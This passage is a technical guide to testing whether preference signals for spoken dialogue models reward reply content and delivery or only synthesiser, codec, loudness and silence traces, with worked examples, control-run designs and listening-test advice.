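| | Synthesiser A | Synthesiser B |
|---|---|---|
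| Good reply | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Bad reply | 1.0 | 0.0 |

With either synthesiser, the good reply scores 0.2 higher than the bad one, so the content effect is 0.2. With either reply, synthesiser A scores 1.0 higher than B, so the synthesiser effect is 1.0.

Suppose that the original data always had A read the good reply and B the bad one. The signal ranks these pairs correctly, by 1.2 to 0.0. In the crossed pairs, where B reads the good reply and A the bad one, it ranks them wrongly, by 0.2 to 1.0. The margins are the sum and the difference of the two effects:

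$$0.2+1.0=1.2\qquad\qquad 0.2-1.0=-0.8$$

The original pairs alone can't show whether a signal reflects content or synthesis quality. A signal with a content effect of 1.0 and a synthesiser effect of 0.2 would also give them a margin of 1.2, but in the crossed pairs, where the better content is synthesised, it would still rank the better content higher, by 0.8.

Testing only pairs with the same synthesiser on both sides would also miss the problem, because the signal ranks those pairs correctly on average. Individual scores vary, however. If the score difference between the two sides of a pair had a standard deviation of 0.5, the signal would correctly rank about 99% of the original pairs, 66% of the same-synthesiser pairs and 5% of the crossed pairs.

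A large synthesiser effect means that the signal responds to something in the audio other than the content, which could be a hidden trace of the synthesiser or clearer pronunciation that users would also value. A small effect is evidence only about the two synthesisers tested, which may share a trace. Testing a reward model on unseen synthesisers, as Lu and colleagues did, helps only if the synthesisers also switch between the chosen and rejected sides.

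Delivery is harder to test this way because synthesiser B may be unable to sound warm. Its "good" reply would then lack the intended warmth, and the gap between good and bad replies would be smaller for B than for A. The developer would need listeners to confirm that both synthesisers produced the intended contrast.

### Pass both sides through one codec

The developer can check for codec traces on only one side of the pairs by encoding and decoding both sides with the same codec and scoring them again. If the preference disappears, it depended on whether the audio had already been through a codec or on some other detail that the codec removed. That detail could be part of the delivery, so listeners should check that they can still hear the intended contrast between the two sides.

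If the preference remains, it could still come from a synthesis trace. For *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026) passed real and fake speech through seven neural codecs. The table gives the error rates of one detector, XLS-R-SLS, for two of these codecs.

| Test speech | Original | After Mimi | After WavTokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
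| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.24% | 1.14% | 18.59% |
| Internet recordings | 7.46% | 13.51% | 46.62% |
| Fake-or-Real, another collection | 10.16% | 24.64% | 51.86% |

On ASVspoof 2019, the detector could still separate nearly all the real and synthetic clips after both had passed through Mimi. WavTokenizer removed or hid much more of the difference between them. Another detector had been trained on real speech that was passed through codecs and labelled "fake". Its error rate on the same benchmark rose from 0.15% to 30.02% after Mimi, as expected if it had learned to treat codec traces as evidence of synthesis.

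For a dialogue model, the most useful codec is the one that produces its audio tokens, because a judge that hears the decoded clips then gets roughly the same information as DPO. The test adds nothing if the judge already receives those tokens.

### Equalise level and pauses

The developer should next set both clips to the same loudness, trim the silence at their edges to the same length and score them again. A change in the ranking shows that the signal responded to loudness or silence, much as the judges in Huo and colleagues' volume test did. The edits must not create a new cue. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) describes an attack on fake-speech detectors that replaces perfect digital silence with recorded room sound. Making the same replacement in both clips would stop a judge from using the difference between their silences.

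Pauses inside a reply need more care than silence at its start and end, because a hesitation before "sorry" may be a good reason to prefer that reply. The developer can equalise the silence at the start and end first, and shorten internal pauses only in a separate test. Aggressive trimming can also cut off quiet speech.

If accuracy drops after trimming, the signal may have lost a cue, or it may perform badly on an unfamiliar kind of audio. Elabid and Arar separated these causes by training and testing with both trimmed and untrimmed audio. The table shows the error rates for one layer of WavLM.

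| Training audio | ASVspoof, untouched | ASVspoof, trimmed | Internet recordings, untouched | Internet recordings, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 1.48% | 7.75% | 18.26% | 17.63% |
| Trimmed | 5.37% | 5.99% | 16.93% | 15.08% |

Trimming only the ASVspoof test clips raised the error by 6.3 percentage points. Retraining the detector on trimmed audio recovered 1.8 of those points, which it had lost by relying on silence that was no longer there. The other 4.5 points are the advantage the original detector had gained from silence or anything else the trimming removed. On the internet recordings, trimming both the training and test audio gave the lowest error, but at this layer the improvement over no trimming was within the margin of error.

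The equivalent test for a reward model is to retrain it on pairs equalised for level and silence. If its accuracy recovers, the model can reach that accuracy without those cues. If accuracy stays low, either the original score depended partly on them or the equalising also removed part of the delivery.

### After training: compare with control runs

A good test result for the preference signal doesn't establish what the dialogue model learned from it. To find out, the developer can train several copies of the same starting model for the same number of updates, changing only the preference pairs or their labels.

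In a balanced run, each synthesiser supplies the chosen side in half of the pairs, so a model gains nothing by responding to the synthesiser alone, according to the earlier balancing formula. If a model gains eight points on an empathy test with the original pairs and seven with the balanced ones, the synthesiser's traces contributed little. If it gains only one point with the balanced pairs, the traces probably account for much of the original gain. But balancing also replaces half of the clips, and the new ones may be worse examples of the intended delivery.

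In a shuffled run, the developer swaps the chosen and rejected labels in a random half of the pairs. Any gain that remains must come from something other than the preference, such as the evaluation or the training procedure. This run can't separate content from synthesis quality, because shuffling removes both from the labels. To separate them, the developer could add a run in which both clips in a pair contain the same reply, and the one from synthesiser A is always preferred to the one from synthesiser B. If this run also produces the gain, the difference between synthesisers is enough to explain it.

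In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used such a design for text reward models. They trained one version with the correct average rating for each prompt, one with those averages shuffled among prompts, and one without them. All three had the same starting model, data order and number of updates. When each version selected the best 30% of replies from a large pool, the selection made with the correct averages scored about 0.1 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4, in all five repetitions. In another experiment, retraining with the same settings reversed the ranking within 15% to 19% of the pairs, so one run of each version isn't enough.

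The developer should also measure how the voice changed, using the same prompts before and after training:

| Measure | Change that suggests a shortcut | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Loudness, before any levelling | Louder replies in every kind of conversation | Livelier speech and stronger stress are often louder |
| Pitch range | Wider or narrower whatever the user's mood | The old model was too flat or too exaggerated |
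| Similarity to the intended voice | A drift towards the voice on the chosen side | Strong emotion can also lower the score |

If loudness rises as much in the control runs with shuffled labels, the preference didn't cause the rise. Stable measurements can't rule out a shortcut, because a faint buzz may not affect any of them.

### Blind listening

Automatic scores can also differ from listeners' judgements. Baroudi and colleagues played three listeners a genuine recording and its clone in random order and asked which was real. On meeting speech, the listeners mistook XTTS-v2 clones for the real recording in only 6% of trials, compared with 27.0% or 35.6% for Qwen3-TTS clones, depending on the cloning method. Yet XTTS-v2 ranked first on a combined score of voice, prosody, pitch and intelligibility. The listeners mentioned missing background sounds, breathing and changes of pace.

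For a dialogue model, listeners should compare replies from the original, balanced and shuffled runs without knowing which is which. One group can judge which reply suits the conversation better, and another which sounds better. All clips should be equally loud, since listeners tend to favour louder ones. The developer needs about 780 independent judgements to have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 55% over 50%. Baroudi and colleagues had about 100 per system and couldn't tell whether the gap between the two cloning methods was real.

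The conversations should resemble those the finished model will have. In the tests by Baroudi and colleagues, the type of recording explained 63% of the variance in the combined score, while the choice of synthesiser explained only 15%.

Listeners could clearly prefer the new model's replies just because its voice is better. To check, the developer can replay the old and new replies after a different conversation, where the words still make sense but the way they are spoken doesn't fit. If listeners prefer the new reply just as often, they are probably responding to its sound. If the preference shrinks or reverses, the new model has learned something about when to speak that way.
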